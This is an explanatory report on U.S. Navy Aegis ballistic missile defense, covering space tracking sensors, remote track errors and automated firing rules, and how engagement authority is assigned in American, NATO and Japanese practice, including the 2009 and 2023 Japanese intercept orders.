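A satellite passing overhead can see an enemy launch site deep inland that is beyond the horizon of a ship or a radar on land. But warning of a launch is easier than supplying a track to fire on. Warning satellites look for a bright engine over a wide area. To support an interceptor, a sensor has to follow a much dimmer object after the engine stops and measure its path precisely.

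The Missile Defense Agency developed the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, or HBTSS, to do this. Two prototypes went into orbit in February 2024. Their main purpose is to track hypersonic weapons, which fly too low for a distant radar to detect early. DOT&E includes ballistic missile threats among the sensor's targets, but only "limited" ones.

In March 2025 the agency used an HBTSS prototype in the FTX-40 test. Timothy McRae, an agency director, said in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Discussion On Missile Defense* (2025) that the satellite tracked a hypersonic target and sent the data through C2BMC to an Aegis ship, whose crew simulated an engagement. DOT&E reports that Aegis detected and tracked the target itself, so it is unclear how much the satellite track contributed to the simulated shot.

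Two prototypes can't watch every likely launch area all the time. Continuous coverage depends on the Tracking Layer, a constellation that the Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building in low orbit. Its first operational group, Tranche 1, will have 28 tracking satellites and four missile defense demonstrators, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Space Systems Command and SDA mark successful launch of first Tranche 1*. Derek Tournear, then the agency's director, said in Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training* that wide-view sensors handle warning and general tracking, while narrower-view ones derived from HBTSS demonstrate tracking for fire control.

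The agency had planned to launch the first Tranche 1 tracking satellites in early 2026, but the schedule has slipped. In June, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Push for More New Sensors to Track Hypersonic and Ballistic Missiles* reported that the agency still expected to launch them by the end of the year, while the launch-listing site Outrocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A* page gives the first half of 2027. GAO, Congress's auditor, had already warned of delays. Its *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) concluded that the agency was overestimating how ready some technology was, and that military commands had too little information about which capabilities they would get and when.

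A companion group of communications satellites is further along. A July 2026 launch brought it to 63 satellites, half the planned number, according to Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026), although the laser links between them remained unproven. They matter to ships because they are meant to relay Link 16 beyond the horizon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SDA Readies for Prime Time with First Operational Satellite Launch*, an agency official gave the example of a link from Hawaii to Guam.

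The agency has awarded contracts for 72 tracking satellites in Tranche 3, and a Senate committee wants at least 45 satellites with HBTSS sensors. In July 2026 the Space Force ordered another 36 tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). Until such satellites are in orbit and working with Aegis, crews will probably still get most of their remote ballistic missile tracks from radars on land and on other ships.

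### Judging a track from somewhere else

When a ship's radar and a distant radar both track the same missile, the crew can check one against the other. With launch on remote, the crew has to fire before they can make that check. With engage on remote, they may never be able to make it, and their judgment then depends on sensors they don't control and on software and people elsewhere that chose which tracks to send.

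They do receive some information about quality. In Anderson's sequence, the remote sensor sends a quality rating with each track, and the firing ship requests its covariance. This is a set of numbers describing the likely errors in position and velocity and how those errors are related. A small error in velocity can become important by the time the interceptor arrives. If σₓ is the uncertainty in position and σᵥ the uncertainty in velocity, and the two are independent, the uncertainty after t seconds without new data is roughly

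σ(t) = √(σₓ² + (σᵥt)²)

Suppose a track is uncertain by 100 meters in position and 2 meters per second in velocity. After a three-minute interceptor flight, the position is uncertain by about 370 meters. New measurements during the flight reduce the error, and the kinetic vehicle's seeker corrects what remains if the target is within its view and the vehicle has enough fuel to reach it.

Covariance describes the errors that engineers expect, but it may not include a mistake in setting up the sensor. A radar misaligned by 0.006 degrees misplaces an object 1,000 kilometers away by about 100 meters. Because every measurement shares the same error, the track can look steady and precise while being in the wrong place.

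This kind of error can also produce duplicate tracks. If two radars report the same missile in slightly different positions, the computer has to determine whether there is one object or two. If it wrongly keeps both tracks, the crew may fire interceptors at a missile that doesn't exist. Merging the tracks of two real missiles is more dangerous because it can hide one of them. Debris makes the matching harder. In launch on remote, the interceptor is already flying when SPY-1 finds a group of objects and Aegis has to match one of them to the target the crew fired at.

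Network delay shortens the decision window and adds to the lag in the track. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and a missile travelling at three kilometers a second moves about 700 meters in that time. The ship's computer can correct for this if it knows exactly when the sensor made the measurement. A clock error of a twentieth of a second would put the missile's calculated position off by 150 meters. The public test accounts don't give the total delay between a forward radar and a firing ship.

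A link can also fail altogether. Anderson's slides list four satellite communications paths in order of priority, with automatic switching when one fails. The required probability that communications will work is classified. If every path fails before launch, the crew has to decide whether its aging track is still good enough to fire on. If they all fail after an engage-on-remote launch, the ship can still send commands to its interceptor but gets no new information about the target. A ship using launch on remote may be able to pick up the target with its own radar if the target has come into view.

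An enemy would have good reason to attack these connections. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment lists cyberattack among the five main challenges for American missile defense and finds that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against it under realistic conditions. Another challenge is getting the system's parts to exchange data and coordinate their engagements. In 2011 DOT&E called for improvements to ensure that Aegis could send and receive tracks of sufficient quality. In fiscal 2013 it found that tests "routinely" revealed weaknesses in coordination, and it reported much the same in fiscal 2019. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how often a crew would face a bad track or which kind of error is most common.

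Remote data can still be better than the ship's own. A radar close to the launch site may have followed the missile for minutes and have a much better track than a ship that has only just detected it. Remote data also gives the crew time to check whether the missile came from a place where they expected an attack, and whether the warhead is heading for something they have orders to defend. But the predicted launch and impact points both come from the same remote track, so the crew has a fair chance of noticing a track that makes no sense and much less chance of catching one that is plausible but wrong.

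Part of the decision to trust such a track is made before the target launches. DOT&E described both the O'Kane in FTM-15 and the Lake Erie in FTM-20 as set up with "remote engagements authorized", meaning that someone had already decided each ship could fire on another sensor's data.

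## Plans and firing rules set before the threat appears

Permission to fire on remote data is one of many decisions that officers make before a missile leaves the ground. They also decide which places to defend, where the ship will patrol, which tracks count as threats, how many interceptors to fire at each, and what rules to set in the ship's computer. The crew makes some of these decisions months before sailing, and headquarters staff far from the ship make others.

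### Which places get a defense

A theater of war has more places worth protecting than its interceptors can cover, so commanders rank those places. The joint force commander leads all the American forces in an operation. Under *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 doctrine on air and missile threats, this commander's staff draws up a critical asset list for each phase of the campaign. Planners score each place on how much its loss would hurt the mission, how vulnerable it is and how likely the enemy is to attack it. Vulnerability includes recovery time, so a runway that engineers can patch overnight may rank below a radar that nobody can replace.

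The area air defense commander then works out which of these places the available ships, batteries and aircraft can cover. The places they can cover make up the defended asset list, which the joint force commander approves. The rest have to rely on passive measures such as shelters, camouflage and dispersal.

The scoring weights depend on what the commander is trying to achieve, although the Joint Chiefs call the scoring "objective". In their sample lists, population centers rank third in two phases of a campaign and fifth in another, behind troops in the field. Planners can also single out a place because its loss would destabilize a coalition or give the enemy a propaganda victory. A new edition replaced the 2017 doctrine in 2023, but the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-01 Counterair* still describes planners using both lists.

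Wreckage from an intercept can fall on a country that has no part in the war. Under the 2017 doctrine, planners are still to put stopping the missile ahead of limiting the debris, because a warhead that gets through will probably do more harm.

### Where the ship waits

Aircraft and cruise missiles can come from any direction, so air defense needs all-around coverage. Ballistic missiles follow more predictable paths, so commanders can position their defenses to face the expected attack. The Congressional Research Service describes Aegis ships operating in European waters to defend against missiles from countries such as Iran, and in the Western Pacific and the Persian Gulf to defend against missiles from North Korea and Iran.

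Software helps officers choose exactly where to station a ship. The Navy runs a planning system called MIPS in operations centers ashore and aboard ships, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy eyes planning software for ballistic missile defense (BMD) aboard surface warships*. MIPS also models the Army's Patriot and THAAD batteries, so planners can fit the ships' coverage to theirs. Prosser, in an article for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes an earlier prototype for a planning team of 13 officers. The prototype gave them several workable defense plans within minutes, and the staff then chose how to allocate their forces.

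Fuel may limit how long a ship can hold the best station. Swicker calculated that a cruiser that had just sprinted 1,000 nautical miles could patrol at 13 knots with its radar at high power for six days before its fuel fell to half. According to the maritime security group CIMSEC, environmental conditions such as weather also affect how crews configure their radar, where commanders station ships and which missile doctrine they select.

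A ship's position can determine whether its crew has minutes to decide or almost no time, so the officer who picks the patrol area may influence that time more than anyone on board.

Operators also study the likely threats in a region and choose which sectors the SPY radar should focus on, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander. If the intelligence about launch areas is wrong, the radar may be focused on the wrong part of the sky when the missile rises.

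### What counts as a threat, and how many interceptors it gets

The joint force commander approves the criteria for labeling a track friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The criteria for an aircraft can include its reply to an electronic query from the ship. A ballistic missile doesn't reply to queries, so the crew must rely more on where it came from, how it is moving and where it will land.

Commanders also set a level of protection for each place on the critical asset list, which is the probability that the place will escape damage serious enough to affect the mission. A higher level generally requires more interceptors. Under the assumptions of the earlier salvo estimate, a third interceptor would raise the chance of stopping a missile from 95 percent to almost 99 percent.

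*JP 3-01* does not specify actual protection levels or the number of interceptors per target. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023) covers planning for ballistic missile defense, but some of its appendices are on a classified network.

### A rule in the computer

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule loaded into the Aegis computer for treating tracks that meet set criteria. The Navy shortens the term to "doctrine," which is easy to confuse with written guidance such as *JP 3-01*.

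Montgomery takes her list of criteria from a 1987 article by John Gersh in the *Naval Engineers Journal*. A rule can test a track's position, course and speed, whether it is approaching, its identity, its reply to an electronic query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. These criteria suit air defense, but they don't include a launch point or a predicted impact point, which a rule for ballistic missiles would probably need. The rule below and its numbers are invented.

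| Part of the rule | Invented example |
|---|---|
| If the estimated launch point | is inside launch area K |
| and the speed | is above 1.5 km per second |
| and the altitude | is above 100 km |
| and the predicted impact point | is within 20 km of port P, a defended asset |
| then | label the track hostile, compute a fire-control solution for two SM-3s and alert the tactical action officer |

Suppose the 1,000-kilometer missile from the earlier example flies from K toward P, and a forward radar tracks it from burnout. The missile passes 100 kilometers about 56 seconds after its engine stops, and it stays above 2 kilometers per second until well after the interceptor has to launch. By 2.5 minutes after launch, the radar has tracked the missile long enough to predict where it will land. The track now meets all four criteria, and the tactical action officer gets an alert and a solution with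 three minutes left to act.

The radius of the 20-kilometer circle is the hardest number to choose. For this missile, an error of one meter per second in the estimated speed moves the predicted impact point by about 700 meters. An error of 1 percent, or 30 meters per second, moves it by 21 kilometers, so Aegis could fail to flag a missile heading straight for the port. A wider circle would flag that missile but also others that would land harmlessly in the sea, so whoever picks the radius has to weigh the risk of wasting interceptors against the risk of missing a warhead.

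### From manual to Auto-Special

The same criteria can lead to very different actions. The fullest public account is in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2018), who visited the Navy's Aegis school at Dahlgren, Virginia, describes four settings for engagements.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the track | Directs the engagement |
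| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Takes a positive action before the missile can launch |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Watches, and can step in to stop it |

A captain can use different settings for different threats. In Scharre's example, one rule puts aircraft under Auto SM and another puts cruise missiles, which may give less warning, under Auto-Special. With Auto-Special active, Aegis is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, meaning it can select and engage targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it.

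Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the school, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats. But a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something when they are also controlling fighters, fighting off patrol boats and facing cruise missiles from several angles. Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, likewise describes the automatic mode as a way to cope with raids too large for human operators in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. He adds that the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. For a similar reason, the U.S. Air Force urges "great caution" with automatic identification in air defense.

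Galluch's team demonstrated the settings in a simulator. The sailors launched in well under a minute in manual and in less than half that time in Semi-Auto. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the tactical action officer turning a key.

That key works the Fire Inhibit Switch, which cuts power to the launchers. Even with Auto-Special active, nothing could fire until the officer turned it. He turned it back as soon as a missile had launched, and in the last run the sailors destroyed their own missile in flight. The demonstration's firing times probably overstate the crew's speed, because the crew faced one simulated track at a time, and for the manual shot Galluch had already ordered them to target it. The times therefore include little of the work of deciding whether to fire.

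Montgomery argues that the switch and the way the Navy writes its rules keep a human in the loop in practice. This description is fair when an officer turns the key for each shot, but in a raid by dozens of missiles the crew would probably have to leave the switch on, and one turn of the key could then permit many launches.

### Who writes the rules and switches them on

Months before a deployment, according to Scharre, the ship's doctrine review board studies the planned missions, the region and the intelligence, and recommends a set of rules to the captain. The board is made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. Montgomery adds that the crew should update the rules when the ship moves to another region.

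The captain approves the rules, and only the captain can activate them unless a written order gives the tactical action officer that power too. Some rules are for when the crew has time to examine each threat. Others are for saturation, when threats arrive faster than people can handle them, and the captain can group these rules so that one button activates them all.

On arriving in a region, the crew runs the rules with the Fire Inhibit Switch off to find out whether ordinary traffic would cause Aegis to fire. This is a good test for air defense because the radar picks up plenty of real aircraft. It is probably a weaker test for ballistic missile defense. The crew may learn that a rule ignores airliners, but not much about how it handles ballistic missiles, because a ship can go for weeks in peacetime without tracking one.

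Rules can also interact. Suppose a second invented rule holds fire on anything rising from a known space center, and the space center lies inside area K. A missile fired from there at port P would fit both rules, and the crew would need to know which one takes priority. Galluch said his crews tested how their rules overlapped. Even so, some of the Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed did not trust the system to run with a human only supervising. They weren't sure how the rules combined, and they knew clutter from weather and coastlines can produce false tracks or hide real ones.

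This kind of caution slows the response. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no rules active, as long as he had them tested and ready. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that cruise missiles hit within seconds of the first warning. Its Fire Inhibit Switch is off and its captain has kept an operator in the loop, as is normal in peacetime. She uses the story to argue for more automation against cruise missiles, but the crew in the SM-3 example has minutes rather than seconds to respond.

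### Automatic SM-3 launches

Most public accounts of Auto-Special concern aircraft and cruise missiles. They don't establish whether a captain can set Aegis to launch an SM-3 without a person's consent.

Crews use doctrine statements in ballistic missile defense. In the February 2013 test, the USS Lake Erie "used LOR [launch on remote] doctrine to launch" its SM-3, according to the Missile Defense Agency. The phrase could mean that a rule fired the missile, or that a rule prepared the shot for a sailor to approve. Anderson's engage-on-remote sequence includes an order to engage, which suggests that a person decides, at least for that kind of shot as the program planned it in 2011.

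The terms "Autonomous" and "Auto SM" can mislead. *Aegis BMD Overview* (Shipman, 2012), a program briefing, lists "Autonomous" as a capability dating from 2004, just above launch on remote. In that position, the word appears to mean that the ship fires using its own radar, without help from other sensors. It is not evidence that the ship fires without people. Auto SM also requires a human action before any launch, despite its name.

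In an interview with Army AL&T, an Army magazine, Scharre said that "air and missile and rocket defenses" already have modes that react on their own, but he did not distinguish between ballistic and cruise missiles. Work also did not distinguish between them when he described "large air or missile raids."

None of these sources documents an SM-3 launch without human consent, and none rules one out. Automation probably helps a crew less when firing SM-3 than when defending against a cruise missile, since a manual shot can take less than a minute and the crew in the worked example has three minutes. That is a reason to expect the Navy to require consent, but it doesn't establish that the Navy does. The reasoning is also weaker when many missiles arrive together, or when the ship has to wait for a terminal shot with SM-6 and the launch window is under a minute.

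### Cases the rules did not foresee

Scharre describes doctrine statements as a way for captains to make decisions in advance. He contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot system in 2003, whose crews could choose among a few modes, but the rules behind those modes were years old and came from the system's designers. An Aegis captain approves rules that the ship's own crew wrote for the region.

The claim holds up well for a missile flying from K to P. People considered that attack when they had time to think, and chose the port, the size of the circle and the number of interceptors. The judgment is only partly the captain's, because port P came from the joint force commander's list and K came from intelligence about where the enemy was likely to launch.

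Suppose a missile from K is heading for empty sea 60 kilometers from the port. It fails the fourth criterion, so the rule does nothing and the watch must handle the track by hand. That is usually the right result, and it saves two interceptors. But a speed error of 2 percent could put the predicted impact point inside the circle, and Aegis would prepare two SM-3s against a missile that threatened nobody. Even if the prediction is accurate, the missile might be a test or a warning shot before a larger attack, and the rule has no criterion that separates the two.

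National policy can have similar gaps. North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles over the weekend of July 4, 2009. American leaders had a clear policy on releasing interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes the policy as unclear for other cases. The launches led to much discussion between the secretary of defense and the regional commanders.

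A space launch causes a different problem because it can briefly meet the rule's criteria. Suppose a rocket carrying a satellite rises from K and heads out over port P. While its engine burns, a computer can estimate where the rocket would fall if the thrust stopped. When the rocket is traveling at 3 kilometers per second and gaining another 20 meters per second every second, the estimated impact point moves forward about 14 kilometers a second. It crosses the 40-kilometer-wide circle around the port in just under three seconds. During that time, the rocket meets every criterion if it is already above 100 kilometers.

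The action in the table would give the tactical action officer an alert that soon stopped making sense. If the action were to fire instead, the ship could launch two interceptors toward an intercept point that the rocket would never reach, because the rocket was still accelerating.

People can also mistake a harmless rocket for an attack. In 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the aurora, and its path and radar signature resembled those of an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. As Scharre recounts, Russian commanders brought President Boris Yeltsin the nuclear briefcase, and he discussed a response with them before they learned that the rocket was harmless. A rule to fire on path and signature alone would not have given them time to find out.

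A board that thought of satellite launches could require the predicted impact point to stay still for 15 seconds before the rule applied. This would screen out a rocket with its engine burning, though not one coasting between stages. It could also delay the response to a real attack by up to 15 seconds, a twelfth of the three-minute window. The crew would lose its chance to fire at a maneuvering missile aimed at the ship itself, because it would have about seven seconds by the earlier estimate.

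## Who holds the authority to fire in American, NATO and Japanese practice

Even with a tested rule and a good track, a crew needs engagement authority, the right to order an interceptor launched. A named commander either holds this authority or delegates it. The crew can use the whole decision window if the ship's captain has it, but spends part of the window requesting permission and waiting for an answer if it rests with a general ashore or a minister in the capital.

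A missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers is in the air too briefly for a government to debate whether to intercept it. The United States, NATO and Japan therefore make most of the political decisions beforehand, but they differ in who makes them and in how much they leave to the officer who gives the order to fire.

### From the combatant commander to the ship

A combatant commander is the senior officer in charge of American forces in a large region, such as Europe or the Pacific. In an operation, this officer either acts as the joint force commander or appoints one. Under the 2017 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, engagement authority begins with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it for air and missile defense to the area air defense commander. The area air defense commander can delegate it further to officers responsible for a region or sector, one of whom may be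 at sea aboard a carrier, cruiser or destroyer.

The Joint Chiefs distinguish engagement authority, the right to fire, from two lesser permissions. Identification authority is the right to label a track, for instance as hostile. Commit authority lets a unit prepare to engage, which for a missile crew means tracking and targeting the object. A joint force commander can delegate commit authority to a low level and keep engagement authority at the top, which the Joint Chiefs say is meant to prevent "inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command". Under that arrangement, a crew could have a fire-control solution and still have to wait for permission from ashore.

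The ship also answers to more than one headquarters. The Navy's own commander in the region keeps operational control of it, because the ship may also have to hunt submarines or escort a carrier. The area air defense commander is often the officer running the air campaign. An Army officer in the air operations center keeps voice and data links to the ship and to any THAAD battery, so that they don't unknowingly both fire at the same missile.

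The chain of command gets longer when a missile is launched from one combatant commander's region toward another's. The commander of the region where it will land normally takes the lead, and the others support. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that a ship's captain could then receive conflicting tasks, and they want commanders to reduce this problem through training and rehearsal.

Two cases fall outside this chain. The president holds a separate release authority for the interceptors in Alaska and California that protect the United States from long-range missiles, but it does not extend to SM-3. In the other case, self-defense, every unit commander keeps the right and the obligation to defend the unit, other American forces nearby, and anyone else named in the mission's rules of engagement. A captain whose own ship is the target therefore needs no further permission to fire. Asking for it would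 be least practical in this case, since by the earlier estimates the ship may have less than a minute to launch.

These rules come from the 2017 edition, which the Joint Chiefs replaced on April 6, 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions some of the new edition's wording, including a revised definition of combat identification. The new edition may also have changed the path of engagement authority.

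### The gap of July 2009

Neither the president's release authority nor a captain's right of self-defense covers a missile aimed at an ally's city, unless the rules of engagement already include that ally. North Korea's launches over the July 4 weekend in 2009 exposed this gap, because nobody had clearly settled who could order a shot at a shorter-range missile aimed at anyone other than the United States.

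This account comes from a 2011 Heritage Foundation report on Aegis command and control by J. D. Williams, a retired vice admiral. Williams had commanded the Sixth Fleet and, in the early 1990s, persuaded the Navy's leaders to take on missile defense, so he writes as an advocate of the program. He reports that after that weekend, the head of the Navy told its air and missile defense command to work out an arrangement with the fleet commanders. The Navy briefed the Joint Chiefs in February 2010, and that briefing and two Navy publications became the basis for the guidance in force when he wrote.

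The Navy's proposal was based on centralized planning and decentralized execution. Senior staffs write the plans and pass down the criteria for firing, and the unit in position carries out the engagement. Williams defends this by arguing that a ship may have an engagement window of "mere seconds". He concludes that the timelines may require the ship's commanding officer to hold engagement authority.

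A late terminal shot at a maneuvering missile leaves a matter of seconds. The earlier SM-3 example left three minutes, enough for one short call. Suppose the ship needs 30 seconds to report the track, the commander ashore takes 60 seconds to decide and 10 to reply, and the crew then takes 40 seconds to launch. The crew fires after 140 seconds, with 40 to spare. If the commander has to ask a superior in the same way, the second call adds another 100 seconds, and the crew is ready to fire one minute too late.

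### Command by negation

Williams answers this with command by negation, in which a subordinate acts on standing authority unless a superior forbids it. In the same example, the crew could start the launch as soon as it had a solution. If the captain wanted to allow time for a veto, the crew could wait up to 140 seconds and still have the 40 it needed to launch. A superior two levels up could also veto the launch in that time, because nobody has to collect approvals in sequence.

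The arrangement also determines what the crew can do if the satellite link fails. If the ship needs approval, the crew can't fire and the missile gets through. Under command by negation, the crew fires, and the superior may learn of the launch only afterward. A commander who fears an unanswered attack will therefore prefer negation, while one who fears that a mistaken or provocative shot could widen a crisis has reason to insist on approval.

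Command by negation gives a superior real influence only if the superior can follow the engagement and reach the ship. Williams wrote that the limitations of the networks of 2011 were narrowing the Navy's options for command and control, and he asked for a network with enough backup routes to survive damage. He also recommended putting in place the means to exercise command by negation over missile defense actions. Even with better links, in a raid of 20 missiles, a staff ashore could veto the whole defense quickly enough but would struggle to judge each launch separately.

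Current practice may be close to what he wanted. The Joint Chiefs describe decentralized control as the normal mode for surface-based air and missile defense. The higher headquarters monitors its units and assigns targets directly only when necessary to distribute fire properly or to keep a unit from shooting at a friendly aircraft.

Williams allows that, depending on the situation, "strategic considerations" may keep the authority to fire at the highest level rather than on the ship. He gives no example, but a plausible one is a rocket that a foreign government has announced as a satellite launch. Even if the ship had a perfect firing solution, the decision to shoot would depend mostly on how that government would react. Leaders might also have days of warning in which to decide what they would tolerate. Neither Williams nor the Joint Chiefs say where the authority sits for a particular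 ship or region.

### NATO takes the council out of the launch

NATO makes political decisions by consensus in the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat. A missile with a range of 3,000 kilometers coasts for about 15 minutes, which is probably less time than any council meeting would take.

At their Chicago summit in May 2012, the NATO allies declared an interim missile defense capability and agreed that a launch order would not need a meeting of the full council. They made the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top military officer, responsible for the mission. Ivo Daalder, then the American ambassador to NATO, said that all 28 allies had tested and validated the command arrangements. At the time, only one American ship was available for the task, along with a radar in Turkey whose operational control the United States was transferring to the alliance.

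When NATO governments entrusted ballistic missile defense to the supreme commander in 2012, they followed an old pattern. NATO (2025) dates its integrated air defense system to 1961 and describes it as under the supreme commander's control from the start. During the Cold War, the system defended against aircraft approaching from one direction.

The supreme commander is an American who also leads U.S. European Command, so the same person sits at the top of both the alliance's chain of command and the American one. Daalder said that American destroyers would come under NATO's operational control when a crisis made it necessary. A destroyer that moves to NATO control still has the same officer at the top, but he then acts for the whole alliance, under procedures its members have agreed on.

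Below the supreme commander, Allied Air Command at Ramstein, Germany, runs NATO's operations center for ballistic missile defense. NATO places the whole system under the supreme commander's authority but does not publicly explain which powers he has delegated to Ramstein. It is unclear whether an officer there has to approve a launch, can forbid one, or mainly keeps the ships and land sites from duplicating each other's work. The answer would matter to the eleven or so people on watch at the Romanian site. Williams expected such sites to begin under purely American command, with their relationship to NATO still to be worked out. The Romanian site has since moved to NATO control.

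Allied governments keep their influence through policy. A committee on air and missile defense policy reports to the council, and the allies welcomed an updated policy at the 2024 Washington summit. General Alexus Grynkewich, the supreme commander, told a Senate committee on March 12, 2026 that NATO was rewriting its standing defense plan for air and missile defense. According to DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026), he expected to finish by the summer. He also cited NATO's recent interceptions of Iranian missiles fired toward Turkey as evidence that the alliance could defend itself.

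Grynkewich did not say what the new plan would change, so it is unclear whether it would move engagement authority. If "decades" is literal, the old plan predates the Chicago decision, and the rules for ballistic missiles must have come from later additions or separate documents.

### Japan's two kinds of order

Japan has gone furthest in writing the launch decision into law. Its ordinary procedure for war is slow by design, but a missile from North Korea can be over Japan in seven minutes. When the government recognizes an armed attack, the prime minister drafts a response plan, the National Security Council reviews it, the cabinet adopts it and the Diet, Japan's parliament, votes on it. An order sending the Self-Defense Forces into combat also needs the Diet's prior approval, at least in principle.

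In 2005 Japan amended its Self-Defense Forces Law to provide a faster way to authorize an intercept. The lower house passed the bill on June 16 and the upper house on July 22. Yoshinori Ono was then head of the Defense Agency, a post that later became minister of defense. The Japan Times' *Defense chief given intercept role* (2005) quotes him as arguing that if a missile was coming, Japan had to shoot it down first and mobilize afterward.

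The amendment covers missiles flying toward Japan when the government has not recognized an armed attack. It also covers other objects, apart from aircraft, that could do grave damage if they fell. The minister can authorize their destruction in two ways:

1. If the minister expects a missile to come toward Japan, the minister asks the prime minister for approval and then orders the forces to destroy it once somebody launches it.
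2. If things might move too fast for that, the minister issues an order in advance, for a fixed period, under emergency procedures that the prime minister approved in peacetime.

Under the second route, the defense minister can order an interception without further approval at the moment of launch, but only within procedures the prime minister has already approved, perhaps long before. The Japan Times left out this earlier approval when it described the new power as one to order interceptions "without approval from the prime minister and the Cabinet". *Effective Responses to New Threats and Diverse Contingencies*, from the Japanese Ministry of Defense's 2009 white paper, describes the second route as a preparation for launches with almost no warning and for missiles fired by mistake.

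The ministry justifies the layers of approval as civilian control of the military. Because a missile flying toward Japan also requires public warnings, evacuation and diplomacy, the ministry wants the cabinet to take responsibility and the Diet to receive a report. A later white paper, *自衛隊の行動に関する枠組み* (on the framework for the forces' activities), puts the destruction of missiles in the same legal category as disaster relief, policing at sea and turning back aircraft that enter Japanese airspace, and puts wartime national defense in a separate one. A Japanese captain who fires an SM-3 under such an order is legally protecting the public from a dangerous object, and nobody has to decide first that the country is at war.

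### The rocket of April 2009

The law's first big public test came less than four years after the Diet passed it. On March 12, 2009, the International Maritime Organization told its members that North Korea planned to launch a communications satellite. North Korea had marked danger zones in the Sea of Japan and the Pacific for April 4 to 8, from 11:00 to 16:00 each day. Japan's government objected that United Nations resolutions forbade the launch whatever the rocket carried.

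Officials thought the rocket was unlikely to come down on Japanese territory, but it would pass over the country and might fail on the way. On March 27 the Security Council of Japan settled the government's policy, and the minister issued an advance order under the law's emergency route, Article 82-2, paragraph 3. The government probably used this route because a fall on Japan was unlikely, and the ordinary route is for missiles that the minister expects to come toward the country. Lack of time can't explain the choice, since the government had two weeks' notice by then.

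The forces set up a joint task force. Two destroyers with SM-3s, the Kongo and the Chokai, took station in the central Sea of Japan. The Chokai had missed its target in its only SM-3 test, the previous November. Patriot units moved to bases around Tokyo and to others in Iwate and Akita, in northern Honshu under the expected path.

North Korea launched a rocket at about 11:30 on April 5, and it passed over Tohoku at around 11:37, heading east to the Pacific. During the flight, the ministry sent the prime minister's office data from its radars and from shared early warning. Nobody fired, and aircraft then checked Tohoku for damage. On April 6 the minister ended the order and recalled the units.

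If the minister had waited for the launch before seeking approval, the two politicians would have had at most seven minutes to talk before the rocket was overhead. The destroyers would have had less time, because an interceptor needs time to climb. The order of March 27 removed the need for that conversation nine days before the launch. It left officers with the factual question of whether anything was going to fall on Japan. This is hard to answer while a rocket's engine is burning, and an engine failure could have changed the answer at any moment.

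### The order of May 2023

Advance orders have since become more routine. Press reports in August 2016 described a standing order that the government would renew every three months to cover unannounced launches. The ministry still announces orders for particular launches, and those from 2023 show in detail what a minister decides.

The first, *弾道ミサイル等に対する破壊措置の準備に関する自衛隊一般命令について* (2023), is dated April 22, three days after North Korea announced that it had completed a reconnaissance satellite. It ordered only preparations, including moving Patriot units to Okinawa and readying destroyers to deploy. North Korea gave notice of its launch dates on May 29, and the minister issued the order to destroy the same day. The preparatory order probably made this speed possible, since the government had needed 15 days in 2009.

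The ministry published a summary of the second order as *弾道ミサイル等に対する破壊措置の実施に関する自衛隊行動命令について* (2023). The legal basis is now Article 82-3, paragraph 3. The provision has moved within the law since 2009 but serves the same purpose.

| Subject | What the minister ordered in May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Commander | The head of Air Defense Command, leading a joint task force |
| Period | Until June 11, unless a further order changed it |
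| Target | A missile or other object, apparently from North Korea, that Japan's missile defense system has confirmed will fall on Japanese territory |
| Weapons | SM-3 or the Patriot PAC-3 |
| Place of intercept | Above Japanese territory or the surrounding high seas |
| Position of the destroyers | In the East China Sea, where they could protect Japanese territory |

The Japanese order is much like a doctrine statement written for people, with conditions and an action chosen by someone who had time to think. The most important condition is that the object is confirmed to be falling on Japanese territory. This confirmation has to be a prediction, because the interceptor must leave the ship minutes before anything lands, and the public summary does not state how certain the prediction must be. Japanese territory includes the sea out to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometers) from the coast.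 The order would not cover an object heading for the high seas 40 kilometers off Okinawa, but a small error in the object's estimated speed could put the predicted impact point inside Japanese waters.

The head of Japan's new Joint Operations Command has since become the commander who directs these measures, with eight Aegis destroyers in the force, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense*, which describes the arrangement in 2026. The ministry's public summaries do not show how far down this officer delegates the decision, so a Japanese captain's freedom to fire is as hard to establish from outside as an American captain's.

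### What politicians keep for themselves

| | United States | NATO | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of engagement authority | Joint force commander or a delegate, possibly the ship's captain | Supreme Allied Commander Europe, with further delegation undisclosed | Commander named in the minister's order, with further delegation undisclosed |
| What politicians settle beforehand | Rules of engagement | Alliance policy and the choice of commander | Emergency procedures, then an order with dates, forces and targets |
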